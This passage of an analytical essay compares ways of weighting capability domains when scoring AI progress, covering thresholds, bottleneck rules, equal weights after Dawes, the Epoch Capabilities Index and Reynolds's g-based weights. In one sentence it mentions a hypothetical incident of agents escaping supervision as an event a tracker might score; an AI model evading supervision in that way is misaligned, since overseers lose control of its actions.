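Another way to prevent compensation is to set a threshold for each domain instead of calculating a total. OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety frameworks, which guide how the companies handle dangerous capabilities, set separate thresholds for areas such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Performing badly in one area therefore doesn't offset crossing a threshold in another.

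A threshold for danger can depend on an event's highest score, while a threshold for achievement can depend on its lowest. Suppose a regulator wants a warning whenever an event scores 7 or more in either domain. Events A and B would both trigger it, but C would not, even though C has the highest total under equal weights. A buyer who wants a system with at least 5 in both domains would accept only C. A stricter mean of the kind Fourati proposes would therefore suit the buyer but mislead the regulator, since it would rate B as a minor event because B, though powerful, is not autonomous.

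Chojecki uses achievement thresholds alongside his index. His level for full AGI requires, among other things, at least 0.90 for autonomy, 0.85 for memory and 0.60 for self-revision, and a system gets the highest level whose conditions it fully meets. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) interprets the ten-domain definition of AGI in the same way. That definition requires parity with an educated adult across the whole profile, so a model with an uneven profile doesn't qualify, whatever its average. The plain average gives the same result at the maximum score, since ten scores capped at 100 can average 100 only if each one is 100. Below that maximum, thresholds and the plain average differ in how they rate a system's progress.

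Thresholds discard most of the detail. A rise in autonomy from 1 to 6 would not trigger the regulator's warning, but a rise from 6 to 7 would. Separate thresholds can also miss combinations. If autonomy and power multiply each other's effects, event C could be more worrying than either event that triggered the warning.

### When a bottleneck rule is justified

Multiplying scores makes the most sense for a task in which every step has to succeed. Suppose an AI system must plan a project, carry it out and check the result, with independent chances of success of 90%, 90% and 10%. The average is 63%, but the chance of finishing the project correctly is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or about 8%. The low checking score limits overall success, since perfect planning would raise the chance to only 9%, while a 50% chance of a correct check would raise it to about 41%.

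This reasoning applies only if each domain is necessary to the outcome and nothing outside the system can supply what is missing. Event B fails the second condition because people chose the problem and put the answer to use, so the model's low autonomy did not stop the process from becoming cheaper. A scorer who asks how much the event changed the world has no reason to mark it down for low autonomy, but one who asks how close AI is to acting alone does.

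Memory is a harder case. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects that under equal weights a system could earn 9 points out of 100 for processing speed while being unable to store any new information. Reynolds doubts that such a system counts as generally intelligent, and says that models relying on long inputs or external retrieval are faking persistence. The objection is fair if the score is meant to describe the model itself. But a firm deciding what work to give a model should count these substitutes for memory to the extent that they work.

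Fourati's evidence for bottlenecks comes mostly from people, whose cognitive abilities tend to rise and fall together and whose reasoning can suffer when working memory is limited. But correlation alone doesn't show that one ability limits another, and AI systems needn't share the human pattern. GPT-5 scored 100 in mathematics and zero in memory storage, so its weakness in memory storage didn't hold back its performance on the mathematics tests, though it could do so on a project lasting months.

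Strict rules can also hide real progress. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the plain average more than doubled, while the harmonic mean stayed at zero after rounding. Fourati calls the harsher versions "excessively punitive" for this reason. On BIG-Bench Extra Hard, the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 answered 34.9% of questions correctly, against 23.9% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, but its harmonic mean was lower, at 6.8 against 9.8. R1 scored zero on two of the 23 tasks, and without those tasks its harmonic mean would have been about 15.

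Kazemi and colleagues prefer the harmonic mean because they want to measure whether a model reasons well in every domain, and R1 plainly didn't. But they also found that models scored below chance mostly because they ran out of usable output length and never produced a readable answer. A very low score can therefore reflect a limit on output length as well as weak reasoning, and the harmonic mean lets that limit strongly affect the overall score.

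Bottleneck rules make more sense for whole systems than for single events. A system may need several abilities at once, whereas an event often matters because it advances one ability, even if the others don't improve. A tracker could let high scores in one domain offset low scores in another when it adds up events, and apply a bottleneck rule only to the systems that exist at the end of the year. But it would then have to score each system separately. Events A and B together include an 8 in each domain, but no single system on the score sheet has both 8s.

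## The case for equal weights

The simplest way to weight domain scores when adding them up is to give every domain the same weight. There are four arguments for doing this: nobody has established which domains matter most, equal weights favour breadth, readers can check them easily, and the scorer has less room to influence the result. Each argument has some merit, but some support equal weights more strongly than others.

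### Ten domains at 10% each

*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, weights ten domains equally, at 10 points each, and defines AGI as a total of 100. The domains come from Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory, which psychologists developed by studying which abilities tend to correlate in people's test results.

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
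| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Memory storage is the ability to keep new information from recent experience. Memory retrieval is how fluently and accurately a model recalls what it already knows, so a model that makes up facts loses points.

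GPT-5 scores at least as high as GPT-4 in every domain, so no set of positive weights could put GPT-4 ahead. The weights affect only the size of the gap and how far GPT-5 appears to be from 100.

In August 2026 the website for *A Definition of AGI* still gave scores for only these two models, and newer models may do much better. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), Khoja, who helped write the definition, forecast a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95 by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a later note on the essay, he wrote that the latest models had made him more confident in this forecast, but he gave no scores for them.

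Hendrycks and colleagues say that they need some weights to produce a number, but that 10% each is only one of many possible sets and other schemes could be reasonable. (Reynolds has since proposed one.) They also warn that the total can hide a serious weakness, such as a lack of memory storage, and recommend publishing the profile alongside the total.

### The lack of an agreed ranking

No ranking of capability domains has general support, but that alone doesn't justify equal weights. A scorer can be unsure whether autonomy matters more than power without having any reason to think they matter equally. Counting a point in one as worth a point in the other is as specific a claim as counting it as worth three.

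Disagreement best supports equal weights when views are balanced around them. If half of a panel would give autonomy three-quarters of the total weight and the other half would give it one-quarter, the average is one-half, which is equal weighting. But if half the panel wants equal weights and the other half would give autonomy three-quarters, the average is 62.5%, or about 1.7 to 1 in autonomy's favor. Choosing equal weights for the second panel would mean siding with half of it.

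A better argument is that equal weights limit the damage from a wrong guess. Correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together, from −1 to 1. On the score sheet, the totals with triple weight on autonomy and the totals with triple weight on power have a correlation of only 0.30. The equal-weight totals have a correlation of 0.83 with the first set and 0.78 with the second. So someone who thinks one domain deserves triple weight, but can't tell which, would do better to weight them equally than to pick one at random.

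### Breadth

Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to give priority to breadth. Equal weights limit what a specialist can score. A model with full marks in three of the ten domains and zero in the rest gets 30 out of 100. Under any unequal weighting, the three most heavily weighted domains would total more than 30, so a model that specialized in them could score higher.

The effect is strongest near the top of the scale. A model can score above 95 only if it earns more than 5 of the 10 points in every domain, because losing 5 points in any one domain lowers the total to 95. If memory storage had a weight of only 4%, a model with no memory storage could score 96. Khoja's forecast is therefore about a broadly capable model, even though it uses a plain average.

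Lower on the scale, equal weights do not reward balance, because the total is a sum and a high score in one domain can offset a low score in another. The limit on specialists also disappears when a tracker adds up events, because the number of events has no maximum. Ten events like event A on the score sheet would add 80 points of autonomy and 20 of power, and another ten would add the same again.

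Equal weights also don't mean that each point is equally hard to gain, so GPT-5's score of 57 doesn't mean that AI has done 57% of the work of reaching 100. Of the 43 points GPT-5 lost, 10 were for memory storage. Khoja and Hiscott think that ordinary research and engineering can probably close all the other gaps, but that memory storage needs a breakthrough on the scale of the first reasoning models. If they're right, going from 57 to 90 could be easier than going from 90 to 100.

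### Checking and steering

Equal weights are easy to check, since anyone can add up the table. They also make errors easier to trace. Each domain counts for a tenth, so the one-point difference between the published total for GPT-5 and Fourati's means that the domain scores, each out of 100, must differ by 10 points in all.

A scorer who was free to choose the weights could change the total substantially. Suppose each of the ten weights can be anywhere from 5% to 15%, provided that they add up to 100%. Putting 15% on each of GPT-5's five best domains and 5% on each of the others raises its total to 70.5. Doing the reverse lowers it to 43.5. The scorer could therefore make AGI look close or distant, as they preferred, without using a weight that looked extreme.

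Hendrycks and colleagues weight the ten domains equally, but they weight the narrower abilities within them unequally. Recognising speech is worth 4 of the 10 points for auditory processing, while judging music is worth 1. In on-the-spot reasoning, induction is worth 4 points and planning 1. If the abilities within each domain counted equally, GPT-5's score for auditory processing would fall from 6 to 3.3 and its total from 57 to about 53. These unequal weights may well be sensible, but a reader who accepts 10% per domain still has to judge them separately.

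### Dawes on equal weights

Evidence from psychology suggests that equal weights can also predict well. In a 1979 paper, *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, the psychologist Dawes compared ways of combining several measurements to predict an outcome, such as a student's success from test scores and grades. The usual statistical method is to fit the weights by choosing the ones whose predictions best match known outcomes. Dawes calls a model with fitted weights "proper" and one with equal, random or intuitive weights "improper".

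The table gives the correlation between each method's predictions and the outcomes. For the fitted weights, the correlation is for cases that weren't used to fit them.

| Outcome | Human judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether patients were psychotic or neurotic | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades in their first year of graduate school | 0.33 and 0.37 (two groups of judges) | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
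| Lecturers' later ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights beat the human judges every time and the fitted weights in two cases out of three. Even random weights did better than the judges, as long as each measurement counted in the right direction. Dawes concludes that people are good at choosing what to measure but bad at combining the results.

Fitted weights did best where there was the most data. The first study had 861 patients and 11 measurements, or 78 patients per measurement, while the study of grades had 90 students and 10 measurements, or 9 students per measurement. Fitted weights are unstable when there are few cases. Dawes estimates that they need as many as 15 or 20 cases per measurement before they outperform equal weights on new cases. By that standard, fitting weights to the ten domains of *A Definition of AGI* would require 150 to 200 models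 with a known outcome, and the paper has scores for two.

Equal weights also do well because many different weightings produce similar predictions. If two measurements X and Y are uncorrelated and have equal variance, X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80. A scorer can therefore choose weights that are well off the best ones and still make similar predictions.

### Whether Dawes's conditions hold for a tracker

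Dawes first standardises the measurements, usually by dividing each one by its standard deviation, a measure of how much it varies. Without this step, he says, equally weighting measures such as test scores and grades would be nonsensical. Kahneman's later summary, quoted in *Robustness of equal weights* (2013), also requires comparable values but allows ranks instead. On the score sheet, standardising means making the small cut in autonomy's multiplier that equalises the effective weights, and it leaves the order of the events unchanged. Standardising the scores in *A Definition of AGI* would be impossible with only two models, because both have the same score on each of memory storage, memory retrieval and speed, which makes those standard deviations zero.

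Each measurement must also have a known direction, meaning that a higher value predicts a higher outcome whatever the other values are. Autonomy and power probably meet this condition if the outcome is how much AI changes the world. They might not if the outcome is how much people benefit, since more autonomy could make some systems less useful or more dangerous.

The score sheet also fails a third condition, that the measurements shouldn't be negatively correlated. Its autonomy and power scores have a correlation of −0.38. At that correlation, Dawes's two formulas would correlate at 0.61 instead of 0.80. The negative correlation is this weak only because event D scores low in both domains. Without D, it is −0.96. Tripling the weight on autonomy ranks the other three events in the reverse order from tripling the weight on power.

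Four invented events can't show how often this happens in practice. Hendrycks and colleagues cite research that found AI systems' capabilities were highly correlated with training compute, which suggests that systems strong in one domain are often strong in others. Equal weights may therefore be safer for comparing models than for comparing events, since a tracker may log an event because it advanced one domain and not another.

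The biggest difference is that a tracker usually has no outcome to predict. Dawes recommends improper models in that situation too. His example is choosing graduate students for their long-term professional fulfilment, which nobody can measure when they apply but which probably correlates with intelligence and past achievement. The same argument could apply to a tracker meant to predict something definite, such as AI's effect on employment in five years. But if the total is meant to measure the importance of events, the weights partly define "importance", so no later observation could show that they were nearly right. Dawes's results are a reason to expect decent predictions from equal weights, but they aren't evidence that autonomy and power are equally important.

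### Splitting and merging domains

One of Dawes's examples resembles a tracker's situation because the people involved disagreed about values. In 1974 the Denver police wanted a new type of bullet, and civil liberties groups objected that it would cause worse injuries. The researchers Hammond and Adelman asked policymakers what mattered and identified three dimensions: how well a bullet stopped someone from shooting back, how likely it was to cause serious injury, and how likely it was to harm bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated the bullets. Because the policymakers couldn't agree on weights, Hammond and Adelman suggested equal ones, and the city council and the other parties accepted the bullet chosen this way.

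The experts' ratings for injury and for harm to bystanders were almost perfectly correlated. If all three dimensions counted equally, as Dawes describes, then harm had about two-thirds of the weight and stopping power one-third. Someone who had listed "harm" as a single dimension would have given harm and stopping power half each and also called the weights equal. The choice may not have mattered much in Denver, since the new bullet was better at stopping people and less likely to injure them, so no positive weights could have put the old bullet ahead.

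How the domains are divided can determine the result on the score sheet. Suppose a scorer replaces autonomy with three domains: how long a system works unattended, how many decisions it makes without approval, and how well it recovers from its own mistakes. If each event gets its old autonomy score in all three, equal weights give event A 8 + 8 + 8 + 2 = 26, and every event gets the same total as when autonomy counted three times. In general, splitting one of n equally weighted domains into k parts raises its share of the weight from 1/n to k/(n + k − 1), here from a half to three-quarters.

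Merging has the opposite effect. Hendrycks and colleagues count memory storage and memory retrieval separately, so long-term memory has 20% of the weight. GPT-5 scored 0 for one and 4 for the other. If a single memory domain took their average of 2, nine equally weighted domains would give:

(9 + 10 + 10 + 7 + 4 + 2 + 4 + 6 + 3) ÷ 90 = 55 ÷ 90, or about 61%

GPT-5 would gain four points without any change in what it can do. A sceptic could instead merge reading, writing and mathematics into "academic skills". GPT-5 has full marks in all of them, so its total would drop to 47 ÷ 90, or about 52%. Merging two domains raises a system's total if their average is below its overall average, and lowers it if above. A scorer who knows the system's domain scores can therefore work out which mergers would move the total in the direction they want.

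Choosing a different level of detail would have a similar effect. The scoring tables divide the ten domains into 47 narrower abilities, ten of which belong to speed. Weighting all 47 equally would raise speed's share from 10% to 21% and cut memory retrieval's to 4%. GPT-5's total would be about 54%, close to 57%, but only because the changes happen to offset each other.

### A division fixed by an outside theory

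Defenders of equal weights can reply that a scorer shouldn't be free to draw the domains. Hendrycks and colleagues took their domains from CHC theory, which rests on more than a century of research on human abilities and underlies most of the major intelligence tests that psychologists give to individuals. Nobody designed the theory to raise or lower GPT-5's score. A scorer who adopts an existing set of domains before seeing any results can't redraw them afterwards to get a preferred total.

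This reply answers the charge of deliberate steering fairly well. It is less successful in showing that the theory leaves only one division to choose from, because another group started from CHC and reached a very different one. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, set out a framework called LAPITHS for judging whether AI models work like human minds. They apply it to Centaur, a language model that other researchers trained to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. Part of the framework is a generality score, which runs from 0 to 1:

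generality = ½ × (average of four cognitive domains) + ½ × (sensory and motor abilities)

The cognitive domains are quantitative knowledge, reasoning, visual processing and language. Centaur covers all but visual processing, so its cognitive average is 0.75. It has no sensory or motor abilities, which brings its generality down to 0.375. If the five domains had equal weights, it would score 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6.

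Da Pelo and colleagues give sensory and motor abilities half the score because they consider the body central to human cognition. Their scheme also uses equal weights, first between the sensory-motor and cognitive categories and then among the cognitive domains, which get 12.5% each. The sensory-motor category combines smell, touch, and psychomotor and kinaesthetic abilities (it also lists vision, which already has its own domain). Counting those four separately would make eight domains, and equal weights would then give Centaur 3 ÷ 8 = 0.375, the same as the nested scheme. Equal weights can therefore give either 0.6 or 0.375 under the same theory, depending on whether those abilities count as one domain or four.

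The researchers varied other weights in their framework by 30% in each direction, and Centaur's overall score ranged from 0.32 to 0.51, but they didn't vary the half-and-half split. Using 0.6 instead of 0.375 for generality would raise the overall score from 0.42 to about 0.48, which is still within that range, so their main conclusion doesn't depend on the choice. But the two figures would give a reader interested only in generality very different impressions.

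The two groups also disagree about what to include. *A Definition of AGI* leaves out physical abilities because it is meant to measure the mind. Da Pelo and colleagues leave memory and speed out of their generality score because they intend another part of their framework to cover them, so long-term memory storage has no weight in their score, compared with 10% in *A Definition of AGI*. In explaining this omission, they list long-term storage and retrieval as a single item, so even the merger that raises GPT-5's score to 61% has some basis in how researchers use the theory.

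Researchers built CHC theory by finding which abilities vary together among people, but two abilities can vary separately without being equally important. A scorer can therefore use the theory to justify counting mathematics and hearing as separate domains, but not to justify giving each of them 10% of the weight.

No theory with comparable support divides the effects of AI into domains such as autonomy and power. The scorer can still publish a list of domains before scoring any events and keep it fixed afterward. This would prevent the scorer from splitting autonomy into several domains after a month of impressive results from agents, but the original list could already have split it.

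## Weights taken from data

A scorer can calculate weights from data instead of choosing them directly. One method gives the most weight to the tests that best separate strong models from weak ones. Another gives more weight to abilities that are closely linked to general intelligence in people. A scorer can also look for the weights that best predict a later outcome, such as faster AI research. All of these methods still require judgement, because somebody has to pick the tests, the comparison with people or the outcome.

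### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, uses the first method to turn benchmark results into its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Nobody sets the benchmarks' weights by hand, because they follow from fitting one formula to all the results:

expected score = σ(slope × (ability − difficulty))

Here σ is the S-shaped function that METR uses for its time horizons. Each model has an ability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The slope sets how quickly the expected score rises with ability.

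All of these numbers are unknown at the start, so Epoch estimates them together, choosing the values that bring the expected scores closest to the real ones. This works because many models have taken several of the same benchmarks. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.1, and a model scores 80% on the first and 20% on the second. The second must then be about 28 points harder. If a later model takes only the second benchmark and scores 50%, the formula predicts that it would score 94% on the first. Epoch can therefore compare models that never took the same test, as long as other models' scores link the tests they took.

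Finally, Epoch rescales the abilities so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. These two values are arbitrary, so only the differences between models' scores are meaningful. Epoch put GPT-4 at 125.8 in *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, and GPT-6 Astra at 167 in a September 2026 page about that model. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon. If that relationship still held, the 17 points between GPT-5 and Astra would equal about 3.4 doublings.

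A model's ability estimate depends mostly on results in the middle of the scoring range. With a slope of 0.1, one more point of ability raises the expected score by 2.5 percentage points if the model is scoring 50%, but by only 0.2 if it is scoring 98%. An error of one percentage point in the test result would therefore shift the implied ability by 0.4 points in the first case and by about 5 in the second. The fit automatically gives less weight to results on nearly saturated benchmarks, because changing the ability estimate hardly changes the expected score on them.

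A steeper slope also increases a benchmark's influence, but over a narrower range of models. Doubling the slope makes a benchmark twice as sensitive at its midpoint and halves the range of ability over which scores rise from low to high. The benchmark's influence fades as newer models approach full marks. The weights in the ECI therefore depend on the model as well as the benchmark, unlike the fixed multipliers on the score sheet.

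### Why signal is not importance

A benchmark whose results rise steeply with the ability it shares with other benchmarks is useful for estimating that ability, but that doesn't make the skill it tests important. Suppose a benchmark measured whether agents stop and ask before doing something irreversible, and models' results on it were barely related to their results on other benchmarks. The fit would give it a shallow slope and little influence, even if a regulator cared about it more than any other test. Epoch warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own domain.

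A domain's weight also depends on how many benchmarks it has. Suppose a model has taken eight coding benchmarks, each implying an ability of 160, and two benchmarks of long office tasks, each implying 140. If the slopes are equal and no result is close to 0% or 100%, the model's estimated ability will be about 156. With five benchmarks of each kind, it would be about 150. Splitting a domain into several parts has the same effect on an equally weighted score, but here the number of benchmarks depends on what their builders found interesting or easy to test.

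Epoch tries to limit this problem by looking for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used. These aims can conflict, since the most widely used benchmarks may all test similar skills. Developers can also train models to score highly on well-known benchmarks, which would raise the models' ECI without an equal gain in ability.

Epoch also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. If a model has 160 for mathematics and 155 overall, its mathematics results are what Epoch would expect from a model with a general ECI of 160. Because Epoch scales each of these indices to the same level as the general one, readers can use them to tell whether a model is unusually good at mathematics compared with other models, but not whether AI as a whole has advanced further in mathematics than in coding.

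The larger problem for a tracker of events is that the ECI scores only models. Neither the cheaper industrial process in event B nor an incident in which agents escape supervision has a benchmark result of its own. The index could supply evidence for some domain scores, but it can't determine how many points of power a point of autonomy is worth.

### A version with four axes

Scoring test-takers on a single ability can also hide differences between them. In August 2026, researchers who had rebuilt the ECI from its published method extended it to four abilities and added nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts. Most people do almost perfectly on visual puzzles such as ARC-AGI but score near chance on the graduate-level science questions in the GPQA benchmark. Many models show the reverse pattern, and a single scale cannot rank people higher on the puzzles and models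 higher on the science.

In the four-axis version, each benchmark has its own fitted weights for the four abilities. The researchers named each axis after the benchmarks that depend on it most.

| Axis | Benchmarks that define it | Leading models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 and other visual puzzles | Probably ahead of average adults, behind experts |
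| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath, questions on chemistry and biology | Ahead of every group |
| Agentic capabilities | Long software and freelance tasks | About level with skilled generalists |
| Older question answering | Mostly saturated tests from before mid-2024 | Unknown, because the newest models haven't taken them |

The lead in science is less impressive than it looks because these benchmarks reward broad recall more than research ability. Still, a single index would not show that models can be ahead of experts on one axis and behind them on another. The four-axis version also predicted held-out benchmark scores much better than the one-axis version.

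The axes depend on the researchers' assumptions as well as the data. Results exist for only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark, and the average test-taker has about six scores. When the researchers fitted the four abilities without further assumptions, repeated runs produced different axes. The axes became consistent across runs only after they assumed that experts were at least as good as generalists at every skill, and that new releases in a model family usually improved on old ones. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, mainly on the agentic axis.

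The fitted weights show how much each of the four abilities contributes to a benchmark result, but not how to combine the abilities into a measure of progress. Someone who wanted a total would still have to decide whether a gain in agentic capabilities counts for more than an equal gain in scientific knowledge.

### Reynolds's weights from human intelligence

In an October 2025 paper, Reynolds criticised the equal weights in *A Definition of AGI* and proposed giving more weight to abilities that are central to intelligence. People who are strong in one ability tend to be strong in others, and psychologists summarise this pattern as a general factor, *g*. An ability's loading on *g* measures how closely it is related to *g*. In people, reasoning usually has a high loading, and processing speed has a lower one.

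Reynolds combines these loadings with judgements about which abilities depend on others:

weight = λ × share of *g*-loadings + (1 − λ) × share of structural importance

Each set of shares adds up to 1 across the ten domains. A domain's structural importance is how much other abilities depend on it. For example, a system that can't store information can't build up knowledge. λ sets how much the human loadings count. Reynolds keeps it between 0.6 and 0.9 because he trusts decades of research on human abilities more than judgements about structure.

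He offers one set of weights as an illustration. The table shows these weights applied to the scores that Hendrycks and colleagues published for GPT-4 and GPT-5. For instance, GPT-5 scored 9 out of 10 for general knowledge, so with a weight of 13% it gets 0.9 × 13 = 11.7 points.

| Domain | Reynolds's weight | GPT-4, points | GPT-5, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 13% | 10.4 | 11.7 |
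| Reading and writing | 12% | 7.2 | 12.0 |
| Mathematics | 13% | 5.2 | 13.0 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 14% | 0 | 9.8 |
| Working memory | 12% | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| Long-term memory storage | 7% | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 7% | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Visual processing | 8% | 0 | 3.2 |
| Auditory processing | 8% | 0 | 4.8 |
| Speed | 6% | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Total | 100% | 29.8 | 63.9 |

Under Reynolds's weights, GPT-5 rises from 57 to about 64 and GPT-4 from 27 to about 30. This is odd because Reynolds complains that equal weights score systems without lasting memory too highly. With his weights, GPT-5 loses 7 points instead of 10 for its zero on memory storage, and knowledge, mathematics, reading and reasoning, where it is strong, count for more. Storage would need a weight of about 17%, with the other nine weights reduced in proportion, to bring GPT-5's total back to 57.

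The low weight for storage has two likely causes. First, Reynolds counts storage and retrieval separately. Together they have 14%, as much as reasoning, but a model that fails only at storage loses half of that. Second, the formula limits how much weight an ability can gain because others depend on it. Suppose an ability had 5% of the *g*-loadings and 20% of the structural importance. Its weight would be 6.5% when λ is 0.9 and 11% when λ is 0.6, the most favourable setting, which is barely more than an equal share.

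Reynolds would not defend these ten numbers as final. He asks AI companies to publish the equal-weight total as well, and to show how the weighted total changes with λ. He also proposes a separate test of whether a model can still recall, after a delay and without outside help, what people have taught it. That test addresses his complaint about memory more directly than any change in the weights.

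His longer-term plan is to replace correlations with experiments. Researchers would weaken one ability in an AI system and measure the damage to the others, or improve it and see whether the system became more stable. They can't ethically weaken people's memories, so the human evidence shows which abilities correlate but not which ones depend on others. Experiments on AI systems could reveal that several domains depend on one with a low human loading, in which case that domain's weight should rise.

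### Whether the human pattern applies to AI

In his later paper on combining evidence, Reynolds says that a finding about one population needs separate support before it can be applied to another. His centrality weights need this support because they apply loadings from human data to AI models' scores.

Some evidence shows that AI models have something like a general factor. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analysed the results of 591 models on 12 tests. Every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73, compared with about 0.45 to 0.50 for people. A general factor accounted for 66% of the variance, compared with 40% to 50% in people, so one number summarises the models' test results better than it does people's.

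Ilić and Gignac expected the tests to fall into four categories of human ability beneath the general factor: reasoning, specialised knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics. But that model produced negative variances, which are impossible. The model that worked had a general factor and a single group combining knowledge and reading. A set of mathematics questions had the highest loading on the general factor, at 0.96. Reasoning did not emerge as a separate group, but the study couldn't test this well because two of its three reasoning tests consisted of mathematical problems.

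The study also covers too few domains to justify Reynolds's weights. None of its tests measured vision, hearing, speed or memory as separate abilities. The domains it did cover (knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics and reasoning) have 52% of the weight in his scheme, and the other 48% goes to domains with no comparable evidence from these models. Ilić and Gignac say the narrow range of tests may also have inflated the general factor, because text-based tests resemble one another.

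Larger models tended to score higher on the general factor; the correlation between parameter count and factor score was 0.54. This suggests another reason for high loadings. If size and better training improve a model at everything, scores on different tests will rise together even when no ability supports another.

Other studies agree that models' scores overlap heavily but disagree about the number of factors. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) examined 156 models on ten benchmarks and found one factor that explained 75% of the variance. It treats this partly as a weakness of the benchmarks, many of which measure the same thing. An earlier study by Burnell and colleagues, which *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews, found separate factors for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. The correlations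 between comprehension and the other two were only 0.43 and 0.51. The number of factors seems to depend on which tests and models researchers include.

It may also change over time. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, grouped models by release date and applied principal component analysis to their scores on four benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics and coding. This method finds the weighted combination of scores that varies most among models.

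| Release period | Models | Variance explained by the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer links the fall from 92% to 64% to the arrival of models built for step-by-step reasoning, which improved more at some tasks than at others. If he's right, a single total describes recent models less well than it described those of 2023. But the 64% figure comes from only four models, which he says are too few to confirm a second factor statistically. Four models allow at most three components, so the first would account for at least a third of the variance even if the scores were unrelated.

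When Krakauer pooled models from all periods on the same four benchmarks, the first component's share of the variance stayed above 90%. Pooling inflates that figure because later models are better at nearly everything, which by itself raises the correlations. After he removed each benchmark's average rise over time, the share was still 81%. His results support a strong common factor but leave it uncertain whether that factor has recently weakened.

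His loadings are more useful for choosing weights. On five benchmarks, the four above plus GPQA, they ranged only from 0.44 to 0.46. Converted to weights, they would give each benchmark about 20%, which is almost exactly equal weighting. In Ilić and Gignac's wider set of tests, the highest loading was 1.5 times the lowest, whereas Reynolds's highest weight is 2.3 times his lowest. The evidence from AI models doesn't rule out unequal weights, but it gives little support for making them as unequal as the human ones.

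Correlation-based weights could be worse still for a log of events. On the score sheet, autonomy and power correlate at −0.38. Once the scores are standardised, the first principal component is autonomy minus power and accounts for 69% of the variance. Used as a total, it would rank event A first, followed by D (the slightly better chatbot), C, and B (the discovery that could change an industry). The component measures how these events differ, not which direction counts as progress. Its sign is arbitrary, so a scorer could just as correctly reverse the order and put B first.

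### Weights fitted to an outcome

A scorer who wants to predict a specific outcome can fit the weights to past cases. The scorer records the domain scores and the later outcome in each case, then calculates which weights would have predicted the outcomes best. If autonomy deserves three times the weight of power for predicting the speed of AI research, a large enough set of cases should show it. This is the only one of the three methods that later observations can prove wrong.

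The main weakness of weights taken from data is that they require many cases. Weighting autonomy and power alone would take 30 to 40 outcomes, based on Dawes's estimate of 15 to 20 cases per measurement. If researchers measured the speed of AI research every three months, collecting that many would take seven and a half to ten years. By then, the relationship between autonomy and research speed might have changed.

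An invented example shows how unstable the weights are with fewer cases. Suppose event A is followed by a 10% rise in research speed and event C by a 12% rise, and the scorer looks for weights that reproduce both figures:

8 × autonomy weight + 2 × power weight = 10

5 × autonomy weight + 6 × power weight = 12

The weights come out at about 0.95 for autonomy and 1.21 for power, so power appears to matter more. If the true rise after event C was 9%, the weights become 1.11 and 0.58, and autonomy appears to matter almost twice as much as power. Unless the two cases' scores are in the same proportion, some pair of weights will fit both cases exactly, so the perfect fit is no evidence that either pair is right. The calculation also assumes that each event caused the whole change that followed it.

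Forecasters therefore tend to choose a main indicator by judgement. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) explains how the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates when AI will automate coding. The group regards METR's time horizon for coding tasks as flawed but the best single piece of evidence. This makes sense for its purpose, since the indicator measures the kind of work the group wants to forecast. The group also gives some weight to the spread of coding agents and a little to predictions from AI researchers.

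Kokotajlo forecasts when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. AI's time horizon can be measured, but this outcome hasn't happened yet, so he has no past cases to fit and must use his judgement to estimate the horizon required. After seeing Claude Opus 4.6, he cut that estimate from three years of human work to one, measured at an 80% success rate. If horizons double every four months, as he also estimates, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

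### METR's report on faster AI research

A report METR published in November 2026 might supply one of the missing outcomes. Its researchers had spent 11 weeks investigating how Anthropic uses its own models to develop new ones. Their main result, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that Anthropic's models have improved at an estimated 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR measured this with the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

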